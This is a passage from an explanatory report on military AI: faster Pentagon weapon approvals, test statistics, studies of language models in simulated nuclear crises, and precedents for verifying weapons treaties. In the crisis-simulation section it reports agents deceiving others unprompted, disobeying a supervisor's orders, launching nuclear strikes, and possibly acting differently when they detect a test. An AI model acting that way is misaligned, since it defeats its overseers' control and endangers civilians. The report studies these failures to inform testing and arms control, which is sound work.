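Soldiers also die because equipment arrives late. When commanders complain about slow approvals, they have in mind threats like the Iranian drone that killed six Americans in Kuwait in March 2026. Hegseth told officers in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He cited Ukraine, where forces have had to adapt their systems quickly as the fighting changes.

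That month Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main rules. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The military services may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials should issue a temporary or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November, apparently of this memo, so some details may have changed.

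A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when further testing is worth the delay. Suppose a system would save two soldiers a month, so delaying it for three more months of tests would lead to six deaths. Suppose also that the tests might find a fault that would otherwise kill 50 civilians. If every life counts equally, the delay saves more lives than it loses when the chance of finding such a fault is above 12% (6 ÷ 50). That chance is probably far lower for a jammer at a desert base, but it could easily be higher for software that picks out lorries near a town.

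Directive 3000.09 already partly reflects this reasoning by exempting many defences against incoming objects from senior review. Air-defence crews have shot down airliners, so these weapons are dangerous, but a base under attack cannot wait for a perfect one. Temporary approval is a good compromise if it is limited in place and time and expires unless renewed. It would also be fairer to require a signed explanation for approvals as well as refusals, because officials who must justify only refusals have an obvious reason to approve.

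Hegseth is now extending the faster approach to autonomous systems in general. In September he announced Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project will move decisions and money closer to frontline units and test systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands, and promised that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by December they had set near-term deadlines for the new command.

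They are right to distrust paper approvals, and exercises with real operators should reveal problems that a laboratory would miss. Combat is a much worse first test, because a unit can often see whether a munition destroyed its target, but an investigation may take months to find that the target was a school bus, and there may be no investigation. Directive 3000.09 requires evidence before fielding, so a combat trial of a new autonomous weapon would need either the normal approval or a waiver, which the deputy defence secretary can grant. That official, Steven Feinberg, also supervises the office that the Pentagon set up in mid-2026 to develop, buy and field its autonomous systems.

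## What can tests show before deployment, and what changes afterwards?

Weapons officials who want to move quickly and those who want more caution both rely on tests. A good result can prove a fair amount about the version tested, under the test conditions, but armies later change the software and use it in wartime conditions that differ from those of the test.

### From labelled images to real operators

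The Pentagon's former Joint AI Center proposed four types of test, according to Davidovic and Regan's *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*. The tests cover the algorithm alone, people working with the machine, the integrated system, and operational use by real users in realistic scenarios. Simulation usually fills some of the gaps between them. The loitering munition from the earlier example might go through the following sequence.

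Testers start with the recognition model. They run it on labelled images that the engineers did not use for training, and count the tanks it misses and the tractors it mistakes for tanks. Images cost little, so the testers can use enough of them to get separate results for snow, dusk and half-hidden vehicles. These results do not measure how the rest of the munition performs.

A simulation puts the whole munition into a virtual landscape. Testers can rehearse events that would be rare or dangerous on a range, such as a bus driving between two tanks, and repeat them thousands of times overnight. But if the programmers never thought to include a lorry under a tarpaulin, testers won't learn how the software classifies one, however many times they run the simulation. Davidovic and Regan think simulated data will often be inadequate for high-risk weapons, and want data from actual conditions.

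Next, engineers connect the model to the real camera, radio and airframe. Parts that work separately can fail once combined, for instance if the engine's vibration blurs the picture. In many systems one algorithm's output is another's input, so a small early mistake can become a large one. Field trials then add weather, dust and real vehicles, but each flight takes time and money.

Finally, soldiers use the system under a realistic workload. Testers measure how many of its mistakes the soldiers notice and how quickly. Davidovic and Regan point out that a system may need testing on people with different kinds of training. A test pilot, for example, might catch an error that a tired conscript would miss.

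The most realistic tests are therefore also the ones that an army can afford to run least often.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the munition has the same probability, p, of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle it encounters, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a mistake is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

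(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n tests without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, testers would see n tests without an error less than 5% of the time. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a mistake | Error rate they support |
|---|---|
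| 30 | below 10% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |

An army running 20 field trials a day would need more than four years to complete the trials in the last row. If one mistake occurs in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the army would need about 475 trials in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back below 1%.

These figures assume that every trial adds new information. If testers fly past the same 30 vehicles ten times each, they have 300 results but may have learned little more than they would have from 30 trials. The same problem arises if engineers correct a mistake and repeat the trials that revealed it. The new version will probably pass, but partly because the engineers adjusted it to those trials.

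Whether the munition is good enough also depends on how often the alternative makes the same error. Davidovic and Regan recommend comparing an AI system with the human or conventional alternative in the same conditions. An error rate below 1% would be an improvement on human gunners who wrongly attack 3% of civilian vehicles, but could be worse than gunners who wrongly attack 0.1%.

### When trials do not resemble the war

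Suppose none of the 300 trials took place in snow, but one in ten encounters in the war does. The trials support an error rate below 1% for the other nine-tenths. They provide no evidence about snow, where the munition might attack every civilian vehicle it meets, so its overall error rate could be as high as 10.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%). Another 30,000 trials in good weather would lower this upper limit only to about 10%.

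A model's performance can fall sharply in conditions that its training data did not cover, a problem engineers call brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious version. Engineers might train a weapon on images from many climates but hold all its trials in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust the model to do better in the trials, they may make it worse in the tropics without anyone noticing until the army sends it there, even though the training data included tropical images.

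An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the failures. A paint pattern that makes the software classify a tank as a tractor might appear by chance on one vehicle in 10,000. It would probably never turn up in 300 trials, and would barely affect the average error rate if it did. But an enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every tank within a month. The error rate would then depend on what the enemy had learned, which no earlier trial could have measured.

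Testers should play the enemy and try to fool the software, because engineers can then fix the weaknesses that turn up, or commanders can plan around them. Even if testers find no weaknesses, an enemy with more time or imagination may find some.

### Language models in simulated crises

Testers can check whether a system correctly identified a vehicle as a tank, but there is often no agreed right answer to whether a government should threaten its neighbour. Language models now contribute to military analysis, and researchers have studied their advice mostly in fictional crises.

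In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of a language model in charge of eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up each country's score for the day.

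All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral situation rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose in that situation. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose them about 7% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not choose them in any of their 30 simulations. By the rule of three, however, 30 simulations without a nuclear attack are still compatible with one occurring in nearly one simulation out of ten.

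Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. They gave autonomous agents high-stakes tasks in which being helpful could conflict with being harmless and honest. Some agents took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being prompted to, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Agents could also disobey instructions and a superior's orders. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, this included launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's command. Xu and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose such behaviour, so the results are good evidence that it can happen but poor evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

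### What newer models did in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The game sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne wrote that almost all the games included battlefield nuclear weapons. No model ever made a concession or surrendered, although the menu of actions offered eight ways to do so.

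The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a scenario had a deadline. It was restrained in the four games without a time limit and lost them all, but it won six of the eight games with one. With so few games, the exact win rates mean little. But the change in behaviour was large, and a tester who used only open-ended scenarios would have called GPT-5.2 cautious.

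Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) chose breadth over realism in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered multiple-choice questions about what a given country should do. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

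In the crisis scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in between 8% and 22% of answers depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

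The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A ministry that asked each question only once could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a model. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in crises and chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

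Nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's 2026 study and rare in the one by Jensen and colleagues from the same year, partly because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the game, which let threats and accidents build on each other. A player could also lose the game, which is not possible in a multiple-choice test.

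### What a simulated crisis cannot show

None of these studies tested a system as an army would use it. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and software tools may behave differently from the basic version and needs separate testing. An army would also have officers deciding whether to follow the model's recommendations. They might reject a rash one, or the model might gradually change what they consider normal. The simulations had no officers, so they are not evidence for either outcome.

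An overseer also needs a human group facing the same choices to tell whether a 10% rate of nuclear threats is alarming or ordinary. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models were, but those people did not play exactly the same game.

The answer options in a test can also distort its results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about crises and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options had left out. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

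Such experiments are still worth running because a bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next, a ministry learns that the model's advice is unreliable, however artificial the scenario. The ministry can then repeat the test with its own configuration, with and without deadlines, before any officer relies on the advice.

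### What changes after approval

A test result applies to a particular combination of software, equipment, people and surroundings. An army can change any of these while the approval stays on file.

Retraining is the most obvious change, but a supplier's software update can have a similar effect if it changes how the system prepares images for the model. The model may also do worse with a sharper camera, because it learned from the old camera's pictures. If commanders add a new type of vehicle to the target list, the old trials contain no evidence about it.

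The change from human approval to autonomous attack can do the most harm, even if the recognition software stays the same. In the earlier example with a strict threshold, about five civilian objects per shift got past the operator and onto the target list. Without the operator, about 50 would end up on the list. A component test would show the same error rate before and after the change.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may shift between these two modes depending on its mission. They mention Russia's Lancet, which has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly includes AI-based autonomous targeting. There is little public evidence of how often its crews let it choose a target alone. The weapon is hard to judge by its design because the same drone could be under close human control one day and under hardly any the next.

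Wartime improvisation can take a system outside its tested conditions even if nobody changes the software. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it had been running for over 100 hours. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that a tiny rounding error in the system's timekeeping had grown with every hour, until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. The Army had not expected crews to run a Patriot for so long, because its designers meant it to move often. A similar weakness would be harder to find in a trained model than in the Patriot's conventional software, which engineers can inspect line by line.

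### Locked versions and limits of use

The simplest way to address these problems is to lock the approved version. Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from the software's files, and the hash changes if anyone alters even one character. A unit can then check in seconds whether it has the version the testers approved. Locking the version also rules out models that keep learning in use.

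However, the enemy can still change after the software is locked. If the enemy repaints its tanks, the locked version performs worse, even though its paperwork is still in order. Locks can also delay repairs. Israeli forces had warned the Americans about the Patriot's timing problem two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, but the corrected software arrived the day after it. A lock is most useful if there is a quick, tested way to replace the locked version.

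To deal with changes in the surroundings, Davidovic and Regan want testers to determine an "operating envelope", the conditions in which they expect the system to work properly. Engineers can enforce some of the envelope's limits in software, but others depend on somebody noticing that conditions have changed. An operator can see snow, but may have no way of knowing that a new camera lens or new enemy camouflage has taken the model outside its envelope.

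### Triggers for retesting

Davidovic and Regan also propose "modular" testing, with clear rules about which changes require which tests. Not every change would require starting again. For the munition, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | All the labelled images, then field trials with civilian vehicles |
| New camera | Labelled images from that camera, then integration tests |
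| New type of target | Every stage, for that target and for civilian vehicles that resemble it |
| New region or season | Labelled images and field trials from there |
| No human approval before an attack | Field trials of the whole system without an operator |
| New crews or a heavier workload | Tests with operators |

Written rules like these would also help lawyers decide when a change is large enough to need another legal review. They are stronger than a general promise to retest when necessary, because an auditor can compare the list of changes with the list of tests. But following them is expensive. If engineers retrain the model every week, 300 new field trials for each version would not be feasible, and the Pentagon's independent test office now has about half its former staff. A realistic compromise is to test every version automatically on the labelled images and reserve field trials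 for changes that affect which objects the munition attacks. Some of the images should stay hidden from the engineers, so that they cannot tune the model to those images.

A rule also has no effect when nobody reports a change. A fielded model's performance can decline gradually, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that operators may be unable to detect this in software that advises commanders.

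### Monitoring in service

Gradual fielding limits the damage from problems the tests missed. Davidovic and Regan compare it with the training of young doctors, who do more without supervision as they prove themselves. An army could use the munition only in open desert at first, and later near roads if it performs well. But an army under pressure might expand its use before there is enough evidence to justify doing so.

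They also recommend shadow testing, in which the software decides what it would do in a real situation but cannot act. This may be the best of the replies, because it provides evidence from the actual war without letting the software hurt anyone. It also produces large samples quickly. The software in the earlier example examined 10,000 objects in a shift, so three shifts would supply 30,000.

Those 30,000 results alone would not justify the last row of the table. Many would be repeated sightings of the same vehicles, and someone would have to establish what each object was. Reviewers could instead check 300 randomly chosen decisions every week. If they find no mistakes, the error rate for that week is probably below 1%, and several bad weeks in a row would reveal a decline that operators had missed. Reviewers need better information than the software had, such as a later photograph or a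 report from someone on the ground, because a reviewer who sees only the same blurred image may repeat the software's mistake.

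## How have weapons treaties dealt with research and development?

Even thorough testing of an army's own software may not reassure a rival that never sees the results. States have sometimes used treaties to reassure one another, and a few of these treaties restrict weapons that nobody has fielded yet. How much such a treaty reveals about research depends on how it separates research from development, what states must declare, and who checks.

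### Limits before a weapon is ready

Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, uses "preventive arms control" for limits on technologies or systems that armed forces have not yet introduced. In 2000, the German peace researchers Götz Neuneck and Reinhard Mutz defined it more specifically as limiting, interrupting or ending the research and development behind a weapon, banning military operations that would use the weapon, or both. Under their definition, a treaty can count as preventive even if it does not restrict research and development.

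Altmann describes four steps for deciding whether early limits are justified. Scientists work out what the technology could do, and then how armed forces would probably use it, including in unusual ways. They judge the results against a list of criteria. If the technology does badly on even one, they look for possible limits and for ways to check that states are keeping them. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control*, sets out ten criteria, which he credits to Neuneck and Christian Mölling. They ask whether a technology would

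- endanger arms-control treaties, break the law of war or help to make weapons of mass destruction
- destabilise the military situation, set off a technological arms race or spread to more countries and groups
- endanger people, the environment, political systems or a society's infrastructure

Autonomous weapons do badly on several of these criteria. Altmann expected in 2005 that if two armies placed such weapons close together, each would be under strong pressure to attack first, and a false alarm could start the fighting. But he found a motive for an arms race in almost every military use of nanotechnology. If nearly every useful weapon fails at least one criterion, the criteria can show which technologies need study but not which ones states should ban. Governments will also want to consider a weapon's military value, which the criteria leave out.

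Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that it may be politically easier to ban a weapon before any army relies on it. However, states also know least about a weapon at that stage and can guess wrong about how it will develop. Before the First World War, they banned poison gas only if a projectile released it, so the ban technically allowed German troops to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A treaty can avoid this mistake by defining a weapon by its purpose, but then somebody has to establish what the purpose is.

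### Missile defence and the laboratory door

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) restricted development more than most weapons treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles, because each side would otherwise have built more missiles to get past the other's defences. Under Article V, neither state could "develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty still allowed limited fixed defences on land, and each side could have up to 15 launchers at test ranges. The US Department of State (1972) listed the existing ranges as White Sands and Kwajalein Atoll for the United States and Sary Shagan for the Soviet Union.

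The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty does not mention research or define development. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. The ban began there because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could verify what the other did inside its laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

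Neither state had to declare anything. Each monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal things from it. Either side could raise suspicious activity in a joint commission, where the other could volunteer an explanation.

The treaty also dealt with dual use. A large radar for air defence or air traffic control might also be able to guide interceptors, so the two states set a limit based on a quantity that outsiders could estimate, a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. They agreed not to build modern electronically steered radars for which this figure exceeded three million, with some exceptions. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna and an average power of 30,000 watts would be exactly at the limit.

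The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, but it made an exception for radars that track objects in space. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking satellites. The Reagan administration declared it a violation in January 1984, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet foreign minister did not admit this until 1989. Satellites could photograph the building, but the argument about its purpose still took years to settle.

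### Thirteen years later, a different reading

President Reagan wanted to develop space-based defences that used lasers and other new technology. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such defences if they used "new physical concepts" (Harbour, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*).

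Supporters of this "broad" reading relied on a statement that the negotiators had agreed in 1972. Under it, the two states would discuss specific limits on defences based on "other physical principles" if these were "created in the future". They reasoned that nobody can create a system without developing and testing it, so the treaty must permit both and restrict only deployment. They also argued that Article V covered only the interceptors, launchers and radars of 1972.

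Defenders of the stricter reading replied that the treaty defined a missile defence by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and mentioned interceptors, launchers and radars only as what such systems "currently" consisted of. They concluded that the treaty covered space-based lasers, and that the statement about future systems made sense for fixed, land-based lasers, which Article V did not ban. The State Department's 1972 explanation mostly supports the stricter reading, because it describes Article V as confining development and testing to fixed, land-based systems. But its passage on future technology mentions only a ban on deployment, which supporters of the looser reading could cite.

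According to Harbour, Congress refused to pay for tests that would break the strict reading. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, acknowledged that the administration had kept its programme within the strict one. The strict reading still allowed engineers to test a part in the open if it could not replace a whole interceptor, launcher or radar. The Clinton administration formally returned to the strict reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

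In 1985 Soviet negotiators proposed banning research on space weapons as well as the weapons themselves. This would have removed the argument over where development begins, but a research ban would have been hard to verify because satellites cannot detect physicists' calculations.

### Declaring nuclear research

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited Iraq regularly, but they concentrated on the material Iraq had declared and missed a secret programme to enrich uranium. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force.

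This agreement covers research directly. Article 2 requires a state to give the location and a general description of research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, specifically authorises or controls the work. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium, making fuel and running reactors. The duty to report private research without government involvement covers only the most sensitive areas, such as enrichment, and the state must make "every reasonable effort" to meet it. The state must also report its approved plans for the next ten years. Article 18 excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research".

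The protocol does not require the IAEA to check every entry in a declaration systematically. If the declaration looks wrong or incomplete, inspectors can request access to the laboratory, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces. A state that cannot give access has to try to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

However, the protocol doesn't cover all the research needed to build a bomb, only the part that produces its material. A team that simulates a warhead's explosion on a computer handles no uranium and does no fuel-cycle work, so its state need not declare the project under Article 2. The protocol's full duties also apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the countries with the largest military AI programmes, choose how much of the protocol to accept.

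### Chemical weapons and the 100-gram laboratory

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 both ban development. Neither lists testing as a prohibited act. Altmann writes that they ban testing too, and it would be hard to test a weapon without first developing or possessing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless a state has them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. Permitted purposes include research and protection against chemical weapons. A state may therefore make a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but may not develop the same agent for use in shells.

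The convention backs this distinction with limits on quantity. A state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals in total. It must declare the facilities that make these chemicals and open the facilities to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes is exempt from these declarations and inspections, but work on protection does not qualify for the exemption. When a state joins, it must also declare laboratories and test sites that it has used mainly to develop chemical weapons since 1946.

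A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection almost anywhere at short notice. No party has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how well such inspections would work against a secret research programme.

The quantities make sense because an army needs a large amount of a chemical to fight with it. But some of the research requires no chemicals. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-discovery software had generated designs for 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. They made none of the molecules, so an inspector would have had no chemicals to measure.

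### A ban on development without inspectors

The biological convention's ban also depends on purpose. Article I bans developing or holding germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It does not mention research, and the convention has no inspection body. A party can consult other parties about a suspected violation or complain to the UN Security Council, where an accused permanent member can use its veto.

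The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and then used it as cover for an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

Since the late 1980s, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual declarations, which now include their research on defence against biological weapons. The convention does not require these declarations, nobody routinely checks them, and in recent years only just over half of the parties have submitted one. Talks on a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats but could expose its defence work and companies' trade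 secrets.

That September, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to find out how well it worked. The US government considered this legitimate defence research. A country that wanted such a bomb would have done many of the same experiments, so an inspector in the laboratory would still have had to judge why the scientists were doing them.

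### Blinding lasers

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and their transfer to anyone. It doesn't ban research, development, production or possession. It also doesn't require states to declare anything, and it doesn't provide for inspections.

Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless consider the protocol a success so far. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the time states adopted it, which suggests that a ban on use can discourage development because few armies will pay for a weapon they may not fire. But blinding lasers had little military value, so they were much easier to give up than software that finds targets faster than an enemy can.

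The words "specifically designed" also make design records relevant, because two lasers that look the same can differ in legality. A laser that blinds people by accident while damaging an enemy's sights is legal, but one that engineers built partly to blind people is not. The expert group's text on autonomous weapons avoids the need to establish the designers' intent because it describes the weapons by what they can do.

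| Agreement | Where the line falls | What states declare | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | At field testing, according to the 1972 reading | Only what they volunteer | The other state, from a distance |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Covers applied fuel-cycle research but not basic science | Government-backed research, some private research and ten-year plans | IAEA inspectors, selectively |
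| Chemical Weapons Convention | Between permitted purposes and weapons development | Past weapons laboratories, and facilities that make listed chemicals above set amounts | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Between peaceful purposes and weapons development | Biodefence research and other activities, in declarations the convention does not require | Nobody routinely |
| Blinding-laser protocol | At use or transfer | Nothing | Nobody |

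### What a count of 128 agreements shows

These five examples are not necessarily typical. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, looked at 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 during a two-day research event at Uppsala University. They distinguished four levels of oversight:

- verified compliance, in which an independent body has access and can confirm what states report
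- demonstrated compliance, in which states report on themselves and nobody verifies it
- consultation, in which parties can raise concerns but no binding procedure follows
- no oversight

About 50 of the agreements, or nearly 40%, had no oversight, making them the largest group. One of the article's headings applies this percentage to "all regulated weapons", but it refers to agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

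The count shows that a military AI treaty without inspectors would not be unusual, and that states have largely stopped creating new inspection systems. But it misses the growth of existing systems. Dozens of states brought an Additional Protocol into force during the 2000s, which gave IAEA inspectors access to more countries, yet the count for that decade is zero. The count also gives a small regional agreement the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

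Some of Wan and colleagues' sorting is also debatable. They include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s in their golden era of independent inspection, but according to Lamberth and Scharre, the SALT agreements and the ABM Treaty relied on each state's own intelligence. The ABM Treaty's text confirms this for that treaty.

Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust when the parties are highly vulnerable to each other. They also write that the most durable inspection systems appeared when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it, which seems to point to distrust instead. We cannot tell from the totals for each decade which explanation is right. For pre-deployment monitoring, the main limitation is that the four levels do not distinguish between stages of the life cycle. For example, an agreement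 can let inspectors count every missile in a silo without giving them any information about the next missile's design.

### What made research visible, and what AI has in common with it

Outsiders could observe weapons research when it needed rare materials, special facilities or open-air tests. Uranium enrichment needs unusual equipment and can leave traces in a laboratory. Nerve agents need particular ingredients. Missile interceptors need flight tests, which satellites can observe. When research required none of these, such as simulating a warhead or copying a germ bomb in a closed laboratory, treaties either left it out or relied on honest declarations.

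Military AI depends little on special materials such as uranium. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, note that autonomous weapons need no ores or centrifuges, and that universities and companies do much of the relevant research. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, add that armies can buy many components on the civilian market and adapt them fairly easily. The main exception may be data. Dahlmann and Dickow point out that civilian sources supply little of the data needed to train military systems, so an army has to collect its own images of enemy vehicles. That takes effort, but a rival could easily mistake the flights that collect these images for ordinary reconnaissance.

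The largest models come closer to needing special facilities, because developers train them in big data centres full of advanced chips. But a data centre that trains a targeting model looks much the same from outside as one that trains a chatbot. The army's vehicle-recognition software would need far fewer chips and could probably be trained in an ordinary office building.

The feature that autonomous weapons share most clearly is testing in the open, because a drone eventually has to fly. But a satellite photograph of it hitting a target cannot show whether a person or the software chose the target. A rule that began to apply at field testing, like the one in the ABM Treaty, would also take effect only at the sixth step of the eight-step project described at the start, after the team had chosen the data, designed the screen and trained the model. It might never apply to decision-support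 software, which developers can test entirely indoors.

The Additional Protocol is therefore the most useful precedent for the early stages. Whether a state must declare a project depends mainly on the project's subject and the government's role in it, and both can be determined for software. States could agree to declare government-funded work on target recognition, for example, but exclude basic research, as the protocol does. This would also avoid much of the argument over a scientist's intentions. But a nuclear declaration is credible partly because inspectors can check it against uranium accounts and surface samples. They would have no comparable physical evidence to reveal an AI laboratory that a state left off its list.

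## Could states inspect one another's military AI research?

Even if a state put all its AI laboratories on the list and let foreign inspectors in, the inspectors would have to work out from the computers, files and engineers they found there whether the state was keeping its promises. How hard that would be depends on what the state had promised. For example, two rivals might sign a treaty under which their loitering munitions may recognise vehicles but not people, and an operator must approve every attack.

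### Four things to examine

Thomas Reinhold, a German computer scientist who works on arms control, divides a military AI system into four components that inspectors could check. These are the training data, the classifiers, the trained model and the weapon that the model controls.

An inspector would check the training images and their labels to see what engineers could have taught the software. Thousands of pictures of soldiers labelled as targets would be strong evidence of a violation. Finding none would prove much less, because a state can show inspectors one set of images and train on another. Its engineers may also have started with a civilian model that could already recognise people. A state would be especially reluctant to show a rival its training images, since they reveal which of the rival's vehicles it has photographed, how recently and from where.

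A classifier is an algorithm that sorts each input into a category. The inspector would read its code and its list of categories, which is quick and reveals fairly little. A category called "infantry" would be hard to explain, but engineers who wanted to cheat could call it "other" or add it after the inspectors had left. Some newer recognition models have no fixed list. Their users type in a description of what to look for, so the same software can find lorries or soldiers.

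The trained model is harder to examine because nobody can read its weights as a list of instructions. Inspectors have to run it or try to reproduce it, as in Reinhold's two main tests. Either test can reveal something about the model the state presents, but not about another model in a different building.

Inspectors examining the weapon itself would check whether it carries the model they tested and whether that model can start an attack without an operator. This check comes closest to what the treaty is about, but its result could be out of date within hours because technicians can load new software after the inspectors leave.

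### Training the model again

In Reinhold's retraining test, the state hands over the data and code it has declared. The inspectors use these to train a new model from scratch, then compare it with the state's model. If the state's model recognises soldiers and the inspectors' model does not, the state's engineers probably used something they did not declare.

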